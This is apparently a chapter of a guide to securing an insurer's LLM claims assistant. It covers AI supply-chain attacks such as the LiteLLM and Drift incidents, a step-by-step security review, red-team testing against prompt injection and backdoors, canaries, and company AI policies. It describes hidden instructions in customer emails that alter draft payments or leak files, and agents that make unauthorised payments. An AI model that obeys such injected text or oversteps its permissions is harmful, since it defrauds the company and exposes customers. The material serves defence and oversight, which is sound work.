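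FutureSearch has since moved its connector to a central server that it runs itself. A poisoned dependency there cannot read files on employees' laptops, and the company has only one copy to audit. When an outside vendor runs the server, the customer's laptops get the same protection, but the vendor decides when the code changes.

### Vendors that hold keys

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. To save those conversations, it needs access to the company's customer database, often Salesforce. The company grants access with an OAuth token, a key that lets one application into another without a password. Salesloft, Drift's owner, therefore stored the keys to many companies' databases.

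Attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Because the tokens were genuine, the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or manipulate the chatbot's model.

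Customers learned about the theft slowly. On August 20, Salesloft announced a "security issue" in Drift and asked them to reconnect it to Salesforce, which cancelled the old tokens. The notice did not mention any theft (Krebs on Security, 2025), so customers who reconnected had no particular reason to check whether their data had been stolen until Google's warning on August 26. Two days later, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the warning to every token that customers had stored in Drift or connected to it, including those for email.

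### Hosted models that change

A model that a company rents can change without an attack. Vendors usually offer a general name that points to the newest version and dated names that each point to one fixed version. An application that uses the general name gets each new version as soon as the vendor releases it.

Versions of the same model can behave very differently. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released three months apart in 2023. The March version correctly told prime numbers from composite ones 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. A new version might follow injected instructions more or less often than the one the insurer tested, and the letters to customers might look the same either way.

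Changes can also break the software around a model. In July 2026, some LiteLLM customers found that their daily spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had doubled or tripled, though their requests still worked and the answers were correct. LiteLLM traced the increase to one of its own updates, which stopped the system from reusing prompts it had already processed, a cheaper option than processing them again. LiteLLM had made the update because Anthropic's newer models handle standing instructions differently, a change it said was poorly documented.

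A company that uses a dated version of a model still has to switch eventually, because vendors retire old versions. It can at least choose the day and run the same test questions on both versions first. If a vendor offers no dated version, the company can run the questions every week and look for sudden changes in the answers.

### Which controls would have worked

No control in this table covers every case, and the theft of Drift's tokens escapes most of them because it happened at the vendor.

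| Control | Cases it would have stopped | Cases it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | None by itself, but it speeds up the response to all of them | |
| Fixed versions with hashes | Both LiteLLM attacks; postmark-mcp, for companies already using an earlier version | Invented package names, Drift |
| Signatures | LiteLLM in March, if LiteLLM had already been signing and users had checked | LiteLLM in October, postmark-mcp, Drift |
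| Internal registry with approval | Invented package names and both LiteLLM attacks; postmark-mcp only if a reviewer noticed the new line | Drift |
| Three-day waiting period | Both LiteLLM attacks | postmark-mcp, Drift |
| Short-lived credentials | Probably LiteLLM in March and October; much of the later use of customers' stolen keys | postmark-mcp; Drift, unless the refresh tokens also expired |

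An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets, packages and services in an AI system, with their versions. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets, so software can produce and search the list. For the insurer, it would include the rented model's dated version, the embedding model and its hash, the provenance record for the fine-tuning letters, and every package and connector. It should also name the credentials each part can access. When news of LiteLLM broke, a company with this list could have searched it and known within minutes which systems to check and which keys to change. Without the list, many companies would not have known they had LiteLLM, because another package had installed it.

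The list can also show which parts a company doesn't need. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including AI developer Mistral's official package. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing the package.

Fixing a version tells the installer to use exactly that release until someone changes the setting, but a version number or label is not enough on its own. The attackers who compromised Trivy moved its existing labels to a malicious release, and in October the "latest" and "main-stable" labels for LiteLLM's container images pointed to malware. A lock file solves this by recording a hash of every package, so the installer rejects any file that differs. PyPI also closed a related gap by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old, Simon Willison reported in September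 2026.

Staying on a fixed version, however, can leave a company exposed to flaws found later. Companies that stayed on LiteLLM 1.82.6, the last clean release before the March attack, avoided the malware. But LiteLLM later disclosed that every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6, had a SQL injection flaw in the part of the gateway that checks keys.

Whether signatures help depends on where the attacker gets in. In March, the bad versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's code repository, so a signature that tied each package to a release would have exposed them. In October, the attacker controlled the system that made the signatures, so the signature was valid. But the build records for the container image named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A company could have rejected the image by comparing the recorded source with the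 expected one, using software that detects the extra hyphen, though few customers would have thought to do this.

An internal registry is a company's own store of approved packages, models and container images, and the only source its computers are set to install from. It is the best protection against invented package names, since unapproved packages fail to install. It works only if somebody approves each new version, because a registry that automatically copied the newest release would have copied the malware too. LiteLLM's paying customers who used its separate private registry were unaffected in October, which suggests that avoiding the public release route helps, even when the vendor runs the registry.

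Waiting before installing an update takes little effort and can avoid short-lived attacks such as the two on LiteLLM, which were both over within three hours. PyPI suggests setting installers to ignore anything published in the last three days. Three days would not have been enough for postmark-mcp, because Koi published its findings about eight days after the malicious version appeared, but two weeks would have been.

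If every company waited three days before installing new packages, security companies would still have that time to look for attacks, because they scan packages without using them. PyPI takes reports from these researchers through a priority channel. Some attacks would probably last longer, though, because fewer people would install the packages early and notice problems, as an engineer did in March when their laptop crashed.

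A stronger objection is that waiting delays security fixes. LiteLLM argues that AI agents can now turn a published fix into a working attack before users have upgraded, and it plans to give the most serious fixes to organisations privately first. Companies therefore need an exception for urgent security updates. Dependabot and Renovate, two common update tools, already skip the waiting period for security updates by default, so an attacker who could pass off malware as a security fix might bypass it.

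Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use what they steal. The master key that LiteLLM exposed in May still worked 136 days later, and a 90-day expiry would have disabled it before the attack. The attacker in October tested customers' cloud keys about four and a half hours after stealing them, so one-hour keys would have expired. Short-lived keys would not protect against malware that uses a key immediately, or that stays on the machine and steals the next one. In March, a temporary publishing token would probably have protected LiteLLM if the scanner had run separately from the step that publishes releases. Malware in that step could have published a release before the token expired.

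Shorter-lived access tokens would have done little to stop the Drift attack, because the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which an application uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. The identity company Okta said that attackers tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. The insurer can ask for the same restriction on any vendor connection that supports it, and can limit the connection to the records the vendor needs. A website chatbot may need to add a new contact, for example, but it has no reason to download the whole customer list.

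## The security review before deployment, step by step

A security review before deployment decides which controls a particular system needs and whether the company can live with the risk that remains. It ends in a written decision on what the system may do, signed by somebody who can answer for it. A company can carry out the review in eight steps:

1. List every part of the system.
2. Class the system by type of deployment.
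3. Map the data it can read and the actions it can take.
4. List the threats at each trust boundary.
5. Choose controls.
6. Test the system with the controls in place.
7. Decide who accepts the remaining risk.
8. Set the events that reopen the review.

### What the published guidance covers

Guidance on threats is more developed than guidance on controls. OWASP keeps one list of risks for LLM applications and another for agents, and *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, explains the difference. The LLM list, reissued in August (OWASP, 2026), covers models that are one component of an application. The agent list, published the previous December (OWASP, 2025), covers models that take actions using tools and have memory that lasts between sessions. Both lists apply to the insurer's claims assistant. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, catalogues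 the methods attackers use against AI systems in *ATLAS* (2026).

NIST has made less progress on controls for LLM systems. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general security framework to AI for companies that already have a security programme. NIST released it in December 2025 as a preliminary draft, numbered IR 8596. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026, but in November the project page, now headed *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as reviewing comments.

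NIST's planned control overlays, the IR 8605 series, would be more practical. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's long-established catalogue, and adapts them to one kind of system. The only outline so far, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI, such as a model that estimates how likely a driver is to have an accident. Companies may have to wait a long time for the overlays on LLM assistants and agents.

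Three newer government documents help with parts of the review. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their limits. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and test very capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. The same month, Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, drafted NIST advice on recording technology risks and reporting them to senior management. In November, NIST (2026) issued a new draft of its attack taxonomy that focuses on agents.

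| Source | Steps it helps with | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM list | 3, 4, 5 | Third edition, August 2026 |
| OWASP's agent list | 3, 4, 5 | First edition, December 2025 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 4 | In use, with monthly updates |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | 4 | 2025 edition final; comments on the new draft close December 18 |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | 1, 5 | Preliminary draft |
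| NIST's control overlays (IR 8605 series) | 2, 5 | Planned; no text for LLM assistants or agents |
| Key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | 3, 6, 7, 8 | Published October 2026, voluntary |
| Witte's draft on technology risk | 7 | Draft, October 2026 |

Anyone looking for the American documents should search for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". According to NIST, an executive order of September 29 made federal agencies adopt the second term, but documents already published keep the first.

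### Steps 1 and 2: list the parts and class the system

The list starts from the AI bill of materials, described in the section on compromised models, packages, tools and vendors. It can leave out parts that nobody installs, such as the system prompt, the shared folders, the assistant's accounts and the people who approve its work. Megas and colleagues count prompts, agents and data among the parts to secure, and their profile is for companies that buy AI as well as those that build it.

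The insurer adds the vector database, the policy library, the claims mailbox and the payment tool to its bill of materials, which already lists models, packages and connectors. In doing so, it discovers that the agent software saves notes between sessions by default. It has no use for saved notes yet, so it turns the feature off, which removes the threat of a false note and the need to analyse it.

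For the second step, NIST's planned overlays at least provide a set of classes: LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The claims assistant belongs to two classes because the insurer adapts a model to its own use and also runs it as an agent. A system in two classes needs the controls for both.

Reviewers use the class mainly to decide how much work the review deserves. A chatbot that drafts advertisements from public information may need only a one-hour, one-page review. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from the section on prompt injection, is a quick way to find the systems that need all eight steps. The claims assistant has all three properties in that rule, so it gets the full review.

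### Step 3: map data and permissions

The reviewers write down who can add to each source of text, who can read it, and how sensitive it is. For each tool, they record what it can do, whose account it uses, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

OWASP calls the problem the reviewers are looking for "excessive agency", and moved it from sixth to third place in its 2026 list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists its main causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The insurer's assistant has all three. Its payment tool can add a new payee as well as draft a payment. Its mail connector can open the whole claims mailbox, although the assistant only needs the emails for the open claim. Letters go out automatically when a handler closes a claim, even if the handler hasn't read the draft.

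OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, much like AWS, advises that each tool should act with the user's own rights and that the system receiving a request should decide whether to allow it. The assistant could then open only the claims that the handler using it can open. This achieves very little at an insurer where every handler can open every claim, so the software also has to restrict the assistant to the claim being handled.

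The map is useful after launch too. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to define each agent's intended boundaries and actions, and suggest planting "canaries" to detect any agent that goes outside them. For the insurer, a canary could be a fake claim file that the assistant would never need for a genuine task. If the assistant's account opens the file, the security team gets an alert without having to recognise the attack.

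### Step 4: list the threats at each boundary

The reviewers examine each trust boundary in order, from the handler's request to the outgoing letter. At each one, they ask who can put text or software there and what that person could gain. They then check the OWASP lists for anything they missed.

A review that concentrates on poisoning, injection and suppliers can easily overlook two entries on the 2026 list. One is "unbounded consumption", which moved from tenth place to sixth. An attacker could email the insurer enormous attachments, which the insurer would pay to process. Invicti notes that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, because a single request can be very expensive, so the list calls for spending caps. The other is "misinformation", which can happen without an attacker, for example when the model misreads an invoice and the insurer pays the wrong amount.

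OWASP's rankings are a poor guide to how likely each threat is. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners accounts for three-quarters of the 2026 ranking. The other quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten on incident count alone. Misinformation ranked near the top by incident count, but practitioners put it near the bottom.

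OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting prompt injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or victims failed to notice. Vulnerability databases also mostly record flaws in widely used products, so an attack on the insurer's own assistant would probably never appear in one.

ATLAS gives better evidence on likelihood because it marks each technique with a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "Demonstrated" ones in a test on a realistic system, and "Realized" ones in a real attack. The reviewers should look up the exact technique, because a broad technique can have a higher rating than its sub-techniques. For example, ATLAS rates gathering public AI models, data and software as Realized, but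 rates the sub-technique of gathering datasets only as Demonstrated. The reviewers should also record which version of ATLAS they used, because MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) announced monthly updates and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

A maturity level shows that an attack exists, but the insurer still has to judge whether anyone would aim it at a claims department. It rates the likelihood as high if an outsider can aim the attack at the insurer without an account or inside help, and attackers have already used the technique on somebody. The likelihood is medium if only one of these is true, and low if neither is. Under this rule, a hidden instruction in a customer's email rates high and a poisoned fine-tuning letter rates low. A false page in the policy library also rates low, but the reviewers raise it to medium because criminals often steal staff passwords.

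The reviewers also need an entry for an agent that oversteps its authority with no attacker involved. The agencies' document calls this an "SI control incident", and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives examples including unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. The definition excludes anything an agent does because of a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, since an adversary gave the instruction. A company that drew its threats only from the agencies' document would therefore miss most of the attacks that worry the insurer.

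### Step 5: choose controls and question the vendors

The 2026 OWASP list tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. The reviewers therefore ask whether each control would still hold if the model did exactly what the attacker wanted. Removing the payment tool's ability to add payees passes this test, as does having the payment system refuse any account not on file. Instructions in the system prompt and filters that look for malicious text fail it. The insurer leaves its vendor's filter on because it costs almost nothing, but does not count it when estimating the remaining risk.

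Until the overlays exist, the insurer can take ordinary controls such as logging and least privilege from SP 800-53. SC Media reports that the 2026 OWASP list maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, so a company can see which of its existing controls apply. In September, OWASP (2026) took over an Agent Control Standard for enforcing limits while an agent runs. The standard is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

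The vendor is responsible for some controls, and the insurer can only ask about them. It can check some of the answers much more thoroughly than others.

| Question for a model or software vendor | What to ask for | Can the insurer check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Which exact model version will we use, and when will you retire it? | A dated version name and a notice period | Partly. Regular test questions reveal a change in behaviour, though not its cause |
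| Do you train on our prompts or letters? | A contract term and an outside audit | No |
| How do you screen training data for poison and test for backdoors? | The method and the test results | No, though it can compare two vendors' answers |
| How often do injections succeed, after how many attempts, against attackers who adapt? | Full results, including attacks through documents and email | Yes, by testing its own set-up |
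| Which sites can your hosted agent reach, and can we restrict them? | A setting that the customer controls | Yes, by telling the agent to visit a blocked test page on the insurer's own server |
| Which keys to our systems do you hold, and when do they expire? | A list of connections and their permissions | Mostly. Its own systems show the permissions, but not how the vendor stores the keys |
| What do you log, and can we export it? | A sample log | Yes, by looking up a request it has just made |
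| Which packages, models and companies do you depend on? | An AI bill of materials | For software on its own machines, yes. For hosted services, no |
| How soon will you tell us about a break-in? | A deadline in the contract | Not until one happens |

The insurer can check a product's behavior from outside, but must rely on the vendor or an auditor to learn what happens inside it. An audit report is more useful if the insurer checks which products and dates it covers, because the vendor may have added the AI feature after the audit. Past notices, such as Salesloft's first one about Drift, give some guidance on the last question.

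If an answer matters and nobody can check it, reviewers should put the worse case on the threat list. The insurer cannot confirm that its rented model is free of backdoors, so it chooses tool limits that would hold even if the model had one.

### Step 6: test the system

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and shows which controls failed and whether anybody noticed, while a series of failed attacks proves much less.

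As the section on prompt injection explained, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the true success rate. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that still fits the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

If 100 attempted attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be 3%; if 300 fail, it could be 1%. These limits apply only to the kinds of attack tested. CAISI's agent, for example, resisted most known attacks but few of those written for its model. A red team also cannot find a backdoor if it never types the trigger, and its results are weak evidence about the next version of the model.

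A company should set the pass mark before the test, according to the harm a success could do. A rough formula is:

highest acceptable success rate = T / (N × L)

T is the loss the company will tolerate in a year, N is the number of attempts it expects in a year, and L is the loss from one successful attempt. Suppose the insurer handles 40,000 claims a year and expects one in 1,000 to contain a prompt injection, so N is 40. It will tolerate a loss of £10,000 a year from each kind of harm.

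| Harm from one success | Loss | Acceptable success rate | Clean attempts needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangely worded letter | £200 | Any | None |
| Wrong payment, capped at £5,000 | £5,000 | 5% | 60 |
| Leak of many customers' files | £2 million | 0.0125% | 24,000 |

The least reliable number is N, which is a guess. If a fraud ring sent 1,000 emails in a year, the acceptable rate of wrong payments would drop from 5% to 0.2%, and the testers would need 1,500 attempts without a wrong payment to show that the assistant meets it. A daily cap on the total the assistant can draft protects the insurer better than a more careful estimate of N.

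No practical test of the model could show a leak rate as low as 0.0125%, so the testers bypass the model and send forbidden requests directly to the mail, document and payment systems. They use the assistant's own account, as if an attacker had complete control of the assistant. To pass, the systems must refuse every request. A refusal by ordinary software is much better evidence than a refusal by a model, although the software's rule may have a gap.

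In the worked example, the testers send 300 emails and rewrite them as they learn what works. Six emails (2%) change the amount in a draft payment. The true rate could be as high as about 4%, which is still under the 5% limit. None changes the bank account, because the payment tool takes it from the policy system. The testers then send 200 forbidden requests directly to the tools. One gets through, because the letter tool attaches documents by number and accepts a number from another customer's claim. The model never made this kind of request in the 300 email tests. The system fails the review, so the insurer fixes the letter tool and runs all 200 requests again.

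Handlers need a test too. OWASP's agent list includes "human-agent trust exploitation", which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes as attackers using people's trust in an agent to get fraudulent approvals. The insurer slips 50 drafts with wrong amounts into the handlers' normal work, and the handlers catch 38, or 76%. Catching that share would cut the expected loss from wrong payments from £4,000 a year to about £960. The reviewers still use £4,000, because in a real attack the email that caused the wrong amount would also have shaped the summary that the handler reads.

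The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where an unintended action could not harm anything critical. The insurer therefore runs its tests on a copy of the payment system with invented accounts. It doesn't warn its security team about the tests, so that it can see which attacks set off an alert.

### Step 7: decide who accepts the remaining risk

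A risk should be accepted by someone whose budget would cover the loss and who can switch the system off. That rules out the project manager, who wants to launch. Security staff can explain a risk, but if they accept it, the claims department has little reason to care about it.

In Witte's draft, the decision is recorded in a risk register, which lists each risk with its likelihood, harm, response and owner. Senior managers combine the departments' registers into a single overview. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a company will take in general, and risk tolerance is the limit it sets for a particular risk, such as the £10,000 in the test. A department head can accept a risk below the tolerance, but one that is above it or too uncertain to quantify goes to the executives. The agencies likewise advise starting or resuming an agent only when senior leadership is satisfied with the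 level of risk.

The insurer's completed register looks like this. The likelihoods are from before the controls, and the last column shows what is left after them.

| Threat | Entry point | Likelihood | Harm | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction alters a payment | Customer's email | High | Up to £5,000 each time | Bank details from the policy system, cap on drafts, handler releases the money | Less than one wrong amount a year, on the test's figures |
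| Hidden instruction leaks other customers' files | Customer's email | High | Severe | Search and attachments limited to the open claim, plain text only, letters only to the address on the policy | An undiscovered gap in those limits |
| False invoice with no instruction | Customer's email | High | Up to £5,000 each time | The checks that handlers already make on paper invoices | Handlers may trust a tidy summary too much |
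| False page in the policy library | Staff account | Medium | Wrong answers to many customers | Second person approves changes, excesses come from a database | Two dishonest employees, or an approver who does not look |
| Poisoned fine-tuning letters | Past letters | Low | Biased drafts when a trigger appears | Provenance record, search for odd phrases that recur | A trigger that nobody found, limited to drafts |
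| Backdoor in the rented model | Vendor's training data | Low | As bad as a successful injection | The same limits on tools and payments | The insurer cannot test for it |
| Altered package or connector | Software update | Medium | Severe | Fixed versions with hashes, waiting period, short-lived keys, check of the mail service's records | Hidden code that outlasts the waiting period |
| Enormous attachments | Customer's email | Medium | A large bill | Spending cap for each claim and each day | Handlers work by hand until the cap resets |
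| Model makes a mistake or oversteps | The model itself | Certain | Wrong letters and amounts | Handler reads every letter, payment system checks the claim | Some wrong letters will reach customers |

The head of claims accepts the risks to payments, estimated from the tests at about £4,000 a year. The executives decide whether to accept the risk of a customer file leak, because the insurer has no credible estimate of its likelihood. They accept it for one year, based on the direct tests and the repair to the letter tool.

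The assistant is approved to summarise claims, draft letters, and draft payments of up to £5,000 to an account already on file. It may not release a payment, add a payee, send a letter that a handler has not opened, search other customers' claims or save notes. Claims above £5,000 go through the old manual process.

The claims department has asked for payments below £500 to go through without a handler, which would save a good deal of work. The reviewers refuse this for the first six months because they have no record yet of how often the assistant's drafts are wrong. After that, they can use the handlers' corrections to judge whether the exception is safe.

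### Step 8: set the events that reopen the review

The approval covers the system that the testers attacked, and that system will change. Published guidance covers the events to watch for in less depth than it covers threats, so most of them come from the cases in the earlier sections. The agencies do advise companies to check that the monitors, logs, limits on outgoing connections and shutdown switches all work before restarting a system after an incident.

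| Event | What the insurer repeats |
|---|---|
| New model version | All the tests, on the old and new versions side by side |
| New data source | Steps 3 to 7 for that source |
| New tool, or a new function in an existing one | Steps 3 to 7, including the direct requests |
| Higher payment cap or wider permissions | The pass mark, the tests and the acceptance |
| Break-in at a vendor, or a bad release of a listed package | Change the keys at once, then steps 4 to 7 |
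| New edition of an OWASP list, or a relevant ATLAS technique newly marked Realized | Step 4, and the later steps if the threats change |
| Handlers' corrections rise or fall sharply | The tests on the model and on the handlers |
| One year with none of these | The whole review |

Each event needs someone who will notice it. The insurer's internal registry will show any new package or connector. Contracts for bought software should require the vendor to give notice of new AI features, and the person who manages the contract should read those notices. If the handlers stop correcting drafts, the model may have improved, or the handlers may have stopped reading. Planting another batch of errors is the only way to find out which.

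The list also has to leave some changes out, or staff will ignore it. A routine edit to a policy page goes through the normal second approval and does not reopen the security review.

Urgent security fixes need an exception here, just as they need one to the waiting period for updates. The insurer installs an urgent fix immediately, switches off the payment tool, and runs the direct requests within two working days. Handlers enter payments manually until the results are available.

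## How companies set, own and revise their AI rules

The security review determines what one system may do. The insurer's staff also use chatbots, coding tools and AI features in purchased software, and most of these will never go through all eight steps. A company's AI policy sets the default rules for all of them.

### What a policy contains

A company can write a separate AI policy or add AI to its existing security rules. Sahadi (2025), in *How to avoid getting into trouble when using AI at work*, reports that in a survey of 349 professionals at US companies by the law firm Littler, 38% of companies had a specific policy for employees' use of AI, 13% had guidelines, and 19% applied older policies. The share with a specific policy may have grown since then. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of security chiefs now have a dedicated policy, but this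 figure covers only companies that can afford a security chief.

A separate document is easier to revise, and it can be short if it refers staff to the existing rules on confidentiality and customer data. The insurer's document has six parts.

| Part | The insurer's rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | A list of named products, each used through a company account | Company laptops block personal logins to AI sites |
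| Data | Public information in any approved tool; customer files only where the contract forbids training on them; passwords and keys in none | Software that scans outgoing text for account numbers and keys |
| New uses | A one-page request, answered within ten working days | The finance team refuses invoices for unlisted tools |
| Agents | A separate account, a named owner, a list of permitted actions and an expiry date for each | The account's permissions |
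| Logging | Prompts, retrieved passages, tool calls and approvals, kept for a year | The software around the model |
| Response plan | Who may switch a system off at any hour, and what they must save first | Two drills a year |

The third column matters most, because staff can ignore a rule that nothing enforces. The first two rules still don't cover an employee's own phone.

The list names the tools staff may use, because a list of forbidden tools would never be complete. *How to actually build an effective AI approval workflow* (Hurley, 2026) cites the security company Netskope, which tracked 317 generative AI applications one year and more than 1,600 the next. Publishing the list also saves work. Thiago Ferreira, a consultant Hurley interviewed, finds that most requests end once employees learn they already have a tool that does the job.

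For the remaining requests, the approver needs to know where the data goes, whether the vendor trains on it and who is liable for misuse. The managing partner of one consulting firm told Hurley that for an agent, they also look at what it can access, what it can do unsupervised and the worst harm that could result. Approval should specify the permitted uses as well as the product. The insurer might let staff use a chatbot to translate advertisements but not to decide claims. Mondaq's *Five Reasons For NJ Employers To Adopt An Employee AI Acceptable Use* recommends that a person review any output before the company relies on it for a business decision.

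Companies that write rules for agents have to decide whose account an agent uses. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Tag gives AI agents independent identities* (2026) describes Claude Tag, an assistant for shared workspaces with its own identity, which administrators set up for a workspace or channel. Its actions appear under its own name in the logs of every connected service, and administrators can cut off all its access by disabling one identity.

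However, an employee who cannot open a code repository can ask the assistant to read it, if the channel's settings allow that. OWASP advises that tools act with the user's rights, which prevents this but makes the assistant's actions harder to tell apart from the employee's. The insurer can set the claims system to open a file only if both the assistant's account and the handler have permission.

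Logs help only if the company keeps them long enough. If somebody plants a page in January and no customer complains until November, three months of logs would not show who had received the wrong answer. But keeping every customer's emails for years creates a new target for thieves, so the insurer could delete the full text after a year and keep the identifiers of the retrieved passages for longer.

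### Responding to a poisoned or injected system

In an ordinary breach, an attacker gets into a computer or an account, and the response team isolates the machine, rebuilds it from a backup, installs the missing fix and resets passwords. A TechTarget guide to AI security policies, updated in June 2025, advises companies to check whether their existing response plans could cover AI incidents. Those plans remain useful for stolen keys and malicious packages, but they work poorly for an assistant compromised by prompt injection.

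Suppose a hidden instruction in a customer's email makes the insurer's assistant draft a payment £900 above the builder's invoice, and a handler notices. Nobody broke in, and the assistant used its own valid account. If the insurer resets the passwords and rebuilds the server, the email will still be in the claim file, and the rebuilt assistant may obey it again. No software update can fully fix the flaw either, so the response plan needs different steps.

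1. **Stop the actions.** The manager on call disables the assistant's account and cancels its tokens, then checks that the old tokens fail. Cline's staff skipped that check in February and left an exposed credential active. Handlers go back to entering payments by hand.
2. **Save the evidence.** The team copies the complete prompt, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and their results, the saved notes, the search index and the model's dated version. Restarting the software or deleting the email first could destroy some of this. The vendor may hold logs that it deletes on a schedule, so the insurer asks it at once to keep them.
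3. **Reproduce the behaviour.** The team replays the saved prompt on an isolated copy with dummy tools.
4. **Find the cause.** The team removes one part at a time. If the wrong amount disappears along with the email, the email is the likely cause. If it persists with no documents at all, the team looks at the system prompt, the software and the model.
5. **Restore a clean version** of whatever the attacker changed.
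6. **Correct the results.** The team searches the logs for every other request that included the same text, then fixes the letters, payments and notes that followed from it.
7. **Test and restart.** The attack joins the set that testers run before each release, along with reworded versions of it.

The third step is easy to get wrong because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a few harmless replays don't prove that the email is safe. If an injection works 5% of the time, 20 replays have only a 64% chance of showing it (1 − 0.95^20), and the team would need 59 for a 95% chance.

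What counts as a clean version depends on the cause.

| Cause | What the company restores | How the restoration can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an email or document | The saved notes; the model itself has not changed | The text stays in the mailbox and comes up again |
| Planted document | The search index, rebuilt from approved documents | Every backup dates from after the planting |
| Poisoned fine-tuning records | A model from before the records arrived, or a new run without them | The company cannot tell which records are bad |
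| Altered package or model file | The last good version, with new keys for everything it could reach | Somebody misses a stolen key |
| Change in a rented model | An earlier dated version | The vendor has retired it |

Backups are less reliable after poisoning than after ransomware, because companies usually notice ransomware quickly. If the insurer keeps backups for 90 days and finds a planted page after six months, every backup contains the page. The insurer can avoid this problem by using the provenance records described earlier to rebuild the index from documents with known editors and approval dates.

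Whoever switches the system off should not need permission from the department that depends on it. The insurer lets whoever is on call in security switch it off, and the head of claims decides when to restart it. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA would leave the restart decision to senior leadership.

### From bans to rules for agents

Many large companies began by banning generative AI tools. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, describes a ban that Samsung Electronics announced in a memo to staff in May 2023, about a month after reports that employees had pasted confidential material into ChatGPT. One had uploaded source code to get help with a faulty database, and another had shared a whole meeting to get minutes. Samsung called the ban temporary and promised tools of its own.

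The ban lasted about three years. Samsung built its own model, Gauss, but it failed to win over employees, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Samsung launches groupwide AI transformation* (2026). Some staff reportedly moved work material to their own phones, used outside AI tools there and copied the results back.

In April 2026 Samsung began a trial of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 2,500 employees. In May it announced that its consumer-products division would get outside tools in June, but only for staff who had completed security training, according to the Seoul Shinmun article by 곽 (2026), *삼성전자, 외부 AI 허용…임원 합숙 교육도 실시*. In *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), OpenAI announced access for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and for the whole consumer division worldwide. Samsung thus went within weeks from banning outside AI tools to adopting Codex, an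 agent that can write and run software.

Samsung's chip division, which holds some of the company's most valuable secrets, is adding AI tools one at a time. The Korea Herald's *Korea Inc. races to put AI agent on every desk* (2026) reports that the division started with Claude and plans to add ChatGPT, then Gemini.

The American bank JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in early 2023 and released its own portal, LLM Suite, about 18 months later. The portal initially had 60,000 users, according to OODA Loop's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI* (2024). It ran on technology from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT. Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, explained that the bank did not want its data to train outside models, NBC DFW reported. By mid-May 2025, 200,000 people were using the portal, according to American Banker's *How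 JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*.

AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026) reports that the bank asks about 65,000 engineers and technologists to use AI tools, tracks their use and classes some as light or heavy users, which may affect performance reviews. Pressure to use AI could make staff less willing to refuse risky uses.

The bank has also changed how agents run. *Claude Code Capped at $2,000 Monthly by JPMorgan* (Blake, 2026) describes a system called Devspace, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in a container, an isolated software environment, and grants it permissions for one task at a time. In earlier trials, developers ran the agent on their own desktops, where it could access much of what they could. Some engineers also have a monthly spending cap, which they can ask to raise. Blake's article is a secondary account, so these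 details are less certain than the bank's public statements.

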